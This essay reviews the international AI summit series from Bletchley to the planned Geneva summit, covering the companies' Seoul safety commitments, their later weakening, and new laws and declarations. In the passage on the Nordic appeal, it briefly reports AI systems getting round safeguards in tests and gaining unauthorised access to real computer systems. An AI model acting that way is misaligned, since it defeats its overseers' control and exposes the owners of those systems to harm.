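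Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The wording of the commitments gives Google some support, because the signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but set no deadline, so a late report may comply. The lawmakers have the better argument about the purpose of the commitments, because a report published weeks after release gives people outside the company no chance to question the decision to release the model beforehand. Google DeepMind also confirmed that it had given the British institute no access before release, so the institute's checks came too late to influence that decision.

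### Promises that became weaker

Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since the deadline. xAI published a draft in February 2025 with specific capability thresholds and a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack abilities. The final version, published in August, dropped both those thresholds and the commitment to outside testing. Google DeepMind's third version, also from 2025, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. An earlier version set one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, at about twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, but the new one only mentions "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul text requires companies to give their reasons.

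The most conspicuous change came from Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals and the danger remains. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director called the decision further evidence that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI and feared that risk could now rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Anthropic published a long explanation, so it followed the Seoul procedure for revisions more closely than xAI or Google had, but its revision removed much of the value of paragraph IV.

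Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds. The seven reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. The panel's finding on Anthropic matches the company's own announcement, and Stelling and colleagues had independently found weaker wording at Google.

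Mistral, which received a failing grade from the same panel, told Axios that the institute's method penalised companies that publish their models for others to modify. Publishing a model does let customers build in the controls they need and independent experts examine it, but a company cannot recall a model once others have copied it. Mistral therefore has at least as much reason as its rivals to assess severe risks before release.

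### From pledges to law

As companies loosened their promises, legislators gave safety frameworks legal force. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must prove their compliance in some other way. Signatories must prepare a safety framework before they put a model on the market. The framework must divide risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and estimate when the company's models might go beyond the highest tier. These requirements directly address SaferAI's criticism that companies' thresholds were vague.

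California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover models that a company uses only internally, which closes the gap in the Seoul text. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A similar New York law, passed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

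California's law lets companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. A developer therefore faces less legal risk if its commitments are vague, and it can keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025 alongside its older and more comprehensive voluntary policy. The pause commitment it dropped two months later was in the voluntary policy.

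The Seoul summit deserves only part of the credit for these laws. METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. OpenAI also had one before the summit, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the leaders met. The EU was already adopting its AI Act when the companies signed, so it would have regulated these models without the pledges. The summit's main contribution was to turn the practice of three companies into a standard that 20 accepted and 12 had met, at least on paper, by the end of 2025. Zhang and colleagues judge that the frameworks then "informed binding regulation" in the EU, California and New York. Hendrycks had predicted roughly this in May 2024. The Center for AI Safety was also right that companies could weaken voluntary promises without serious penalty.

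## Whether the summit process lost momentum after Seoul

Critics in 2024 judged the summ process's momentum mainly by who attended. Other measures are the number of signatories, the attention given to severe risks, and whether governments keep their promises. At the two summits after Seoul, attendance and signatures rose steeply, but the focus moved to other subjects and severe risks almost disappeared from the final texts. Meanwhile, legislators in Europe and the United States gave legal force to the pledges companies had made at the summits.

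| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 28 countries, about 150 people | 19 countries at the ministers' session | Over 100 countries, more than 1,000 people | Over 100 countries |
| Countries signing the widest text | 28 | 27 | 58 | 86 |
| Severe risks in that text | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control | Help with chemical or biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | None named | None named |
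| Follow-through on severe risks | Scientific report published | Institutes' network met, shared thresholds never agreed | No new promise to keep | No new promise to keep |

The attendance figures are only roughly comparable because the Paris and New Delhi summits admitted far more businesses, researchers and campaigners than the first two summits did.

### How Paris and New Delhi changed the subject

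The word "safety" had already been dropped from the summit's title in Seoul. France held the next meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India called the one after that the AI Impact Summit. President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired the Paris summit together, and its agenda included jobs, the environment and investment. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told delegates that "the biggest risk is missing out". Severe risks came under the theme "Trust in AI", where the organisers planned to discuss Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, published twelve days before the summit.

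China was among the 58 countries that signed the Paris statement, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). Climate Action counted 61, a figure that probably includes late signatures. The statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada also published, lists "safe" alongside other adjectives such as "ethical" and "human-centric". The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. They singled out one risk for further work, the threat that false or misleading content poses to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons or models that escape human control.

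The Paris summit produced results on the subjects it focused on. France announced a foundation with $400 million for open data and software, and the International Energy Agency promised an observatory on AI's electricity use. The summit produced almost nothing on severe risks because France, the host, chose other priorities.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement for different reasons, which a count of missing signatures does not show. The British government said the statement did not go far enough on global governance or national security. The American objection, to judge by Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, was that governments were planning too much regulation. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he told other leaders not to cooperate on AI with authoritarian regimes.

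In New Delhi a year later, the United States, Britain and China all signed the declaration. By the close of the summit, 86 countries had endorsed it, three times as many as at Bletchley. They called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relied on voluntary initiatives to achieve it. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The same government signed the declaration, which suggests that it required little of its signatories.

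Rishi Sunak said at Bletchley that a serious strategy for AI safety "has to begin with engaging all the world's ...", in remarks carried by GovInsider's *The UK’s AI Safety Summit*. China did not sign the Seoul text and the United States did not sign the Paris one, so New Delhi, where both signed, was the first summit since Bletchley to meet that standard. But the New Delhi text had little to do with the safety strategy Sunak described, and signing it did not bring the two countries together. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing paper for a dialogue that July, described them as moving further apart.

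### What became of two promises made in Seoul

The ministers in Seoul planned to work out shared risk thresholds before the French summit. Follow-through is easiest to judge on plans like this one, with a specific task and date. The thresholds would have given governments a common standard for when a model is too dangerous to release.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no new date for agreeing on them. In November 2026, Macron brought leaders and companies together again to sign a new declaration on severe risks, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it still had no shared risk limits. The idea of thresholds has survived in the EU's Code of Practice, but two and a half years after Seoul, nobody has produced an international version. This is the hardest evidence of lost momentum to dismiss, because the governments set this goal themselves.

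Cooperation between AI safety institutes went better. In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, according to the UK government text, the leaders announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and listed possible joint work, such as exchanging tests, sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents. GZERO Media's *National safety institutes assemble* later dated the network's formation to Seoul, and Bay News 9's *Biden administration set to host global summit on AI safety in November* (2024) reported that the countries decided there to launch it. The leaders had promised less than these reports suggest, so what followed deserves more credit.

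The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, six months after Seoul. Kenya had joined the group that signed the annex, while Germany and Italy were represented only through the EU. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run a joint test on one of Meta's models, which showed them how much small differences in method could change a result. Britain also held a conference in the city that week, announced in the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, where developers were due to set out their safety frameworks. In late 2024, officials were doing much of the routine work that the Seoul texts had called for.

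The politics changed soon afterwards, and the British and American institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

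The new name describes a narrower job. Under the Seoul annex the institutes were to advance "the science of AI safety", and the network now concentrates on how to measure what models can do. This is partly a retreat, because measuring a model's abilities does not settle how much danger a government should accept. The narrower job may also be why the network still exists. An American administration that dislikes international rules can take part in a technical body without appearing to endorse any. Anyone who wanted to enforce a threshold would also need reliable tests first. In November 2026 the signatories of Macron's declaration named the network as a way to make test results comparable across countries.

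### The argument over the series itself

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, gives the fullest favourable account of the early summits. It calls the first two successful for three reasons. They dealt with the most capable AI systems, which no other forum was set up to do. They recurred often enough to hold participants to account, even without a treaty or a secretariat. They also led to action, including pledges that gave safety teams inside companies more influence. The memo's main example of how this worked is Seoul, where companies promised to present their frameworks in Paris, so that each summit served as the deadline for promises made at the previous one.

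The memo's distinction between three possible scopes for a summit also helps answer the complaint that Seoul diluted the agenda. Bletchley dealt with the safety of advanced AI, Seoul added the opportunities those systems offer, and Paris added general topics such as culture and the future of work. The researchers thought the Seoul approach could attract more participants without losing its focus. They were more worried that the Paris approach might draw the summits into wider disputes, such as those over social media, so on this view the important change came after Seoul.

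One proposal was to run the summits on two tracks, out of concern that competing initiatives could cause political attention to wane and the summits' focus "to drift". A core group of countries with advanced AI industries would work with the leading companies on severe risks, and a larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public. Three successive hosts would plan the agenda together so that no single host could change the subject.

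The memo has two weaknesses as evidence. The researchers finished it before the Paris summit, so they counted the companies' promises as an achievement before it was clear whether the companies would meet the deadline. Several of its 30 authors had also taken part in the summit process. Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI, Bengio led the scientific report, Brian Tse had addressed the ministers in Seoul, and two authors worked at Google DeepMind, which had signed the commitments. People who had worked on the summits were likely to think well of them, which makes their warning about drift more persuasive. The Paris summit bore out that warning within weeks.

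The sharpest criticism came from people who had wanted the series to succeed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" because it had not done enough about the risks. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, voiced similar concerns. Kevin Roose, who covered the summit for The New York Times, was most surprised that policymakers did not seem to grasp how soon powerful systems might arrive. If Roose was right, governments were spending less time on severe risks while the models that might cause them were improving fast, and the problem extended beyond one host's agenda.

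Amodei is not a neutral judge, since Anthropic builds such models. But the texts support the criticism, because nothing in the Paris or New Delhi declarations is as specific as the paragraph on weapons and loss of control that 27 countries had accepted in Seoul. The regular rhythm praised in the Oxford memo has also weakened. Bletchley and Seoul were less than seven months apart. The next gaps were nearly nine months and then a year, and the gap between New Delhi and the coming Geneva summit will be sixteen months.

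### Severe risks return outside the series

Heads of government took up the subject again in the autumn of 2026, without waiting for the next summit. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal cites as its reason recent events in which AI systems got round the safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and a study of whether to create an international institution that would set standards, help to verify them, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

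Leaders and ministers from 20 countries initially signed the appeal, along with the president of the European Commission. The 20 countries included Canada and the Netherlands, whose expected absence from Seoul had started the talk of decline. The United States, China and the Seoul summit's two hosts, Britain and South Korea, were not among the initial signatories. By 20 November, 32 states supported the appeal, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a report from the UN's news service.

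Macron's new declaration followed on 9 November, at a meeting outside the summit series. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. Developers promised to have ways of shutting their models down, "including during training and internal use". The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul commitments on internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish test results in a standard format and to give whistleblowers confidential channels.

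The Paris Call has some of the same faults. It sets no dates, and developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate". CeSIA, the French AI safety centre where one of the Oxford memo's lead authors worked, told Stanciuc that the text lacked teeth. Google and Meta, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign this time. Neither did China or the United States, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

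Reports differ on how many governments took part. Stanciuc named six countries the next day, while the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Two weeks later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders". Even the highest figure is less than a third of the number of countries that signed in Paris in 2025, though the smaller group agreed to much more.

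The preamble lists the earlier work the signatories were building on, including the G7's code of conduct process, a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 and the Nordic appeal. The only item from the summit series is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul. France had hosted its own summit since then, but its government still cited the commitments from Seoul, the summit that critics had called the end of the movement.

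### Bridgetown and Geneva

The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The UN had expected about 150 participants, in person and online, but 谭 (2026) reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language Xinhua dispatch, that more than 250 took part. They came from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. Global Issues reported beforehand that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were expected. The organisers left military uses of AI off the agenda, as earlier summits had.

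António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to start work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that could not manage these alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres wanted it ready within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had lowered expectations, saying, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use the framework to build their own safety bodies.

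The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is mostly about money and capacity. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of computer chips that countries could share. The hosts argued that safety and development are connected, even if this focus may look like another case of safety giving way to development. They said a country that buys its AI from abroad cannot protect its people if it has no means of testing it. Gill pointed out that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to have a "kill switch" that would let a small state cut off a model in an emergency.

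Bridgetown resembles Bletchley more than either Paris or New Delhi did, since it had safety in its title and risk at the centre of its agenda, but it has different origins. Gill presented it as building on the Nordic appeal and the Paris Call, and Finland's minister Lulu Ranne also linked it to the Nordic appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). By then the UN was running two permanent bodies, a scientific panel that reports every year and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN News (2025) expected to become the world's main forum on the subject. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Guterres said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

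The UN has therefore taken over the work of bringing in the countries that Bletchley left out, which Paris and New Delhi had focused on, and has combined it with safety, the subject those two summits had dropped. It has not replaced the small meetings where leading governments bargained with leading developers. Bridgetown had no negotiated outcome, and the nearest successor to those meetings is the Paris Call. The Oxford memo had recommended that the summits focus on advanced AI and leave wider matters to a second track and to the UN. By the end of 2026 the roles had nearly reversed, as the UN had held a summit on safety and the original summit series covered almost everything.

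At least two more summits are planned. The next will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) calls it the fifth international summit on AI governance, after Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its priorities are prosperity and the safe, responsible use of AI. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will steer the summit, which will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates would host the 2028 summit.

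The Swiss set these priorities in August, before the Nordic appeal, and said they would leave room for new developments. The Geneva summit could give severe risks a larger place, and it falls five months before Guterres's deadline for a framework, but there are reasons to doubt that it will be used that way. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, whose ministry is leading the preparations, said in July that international governance of AI was welcome if it was "minimal". Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and a new secretary-general will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.
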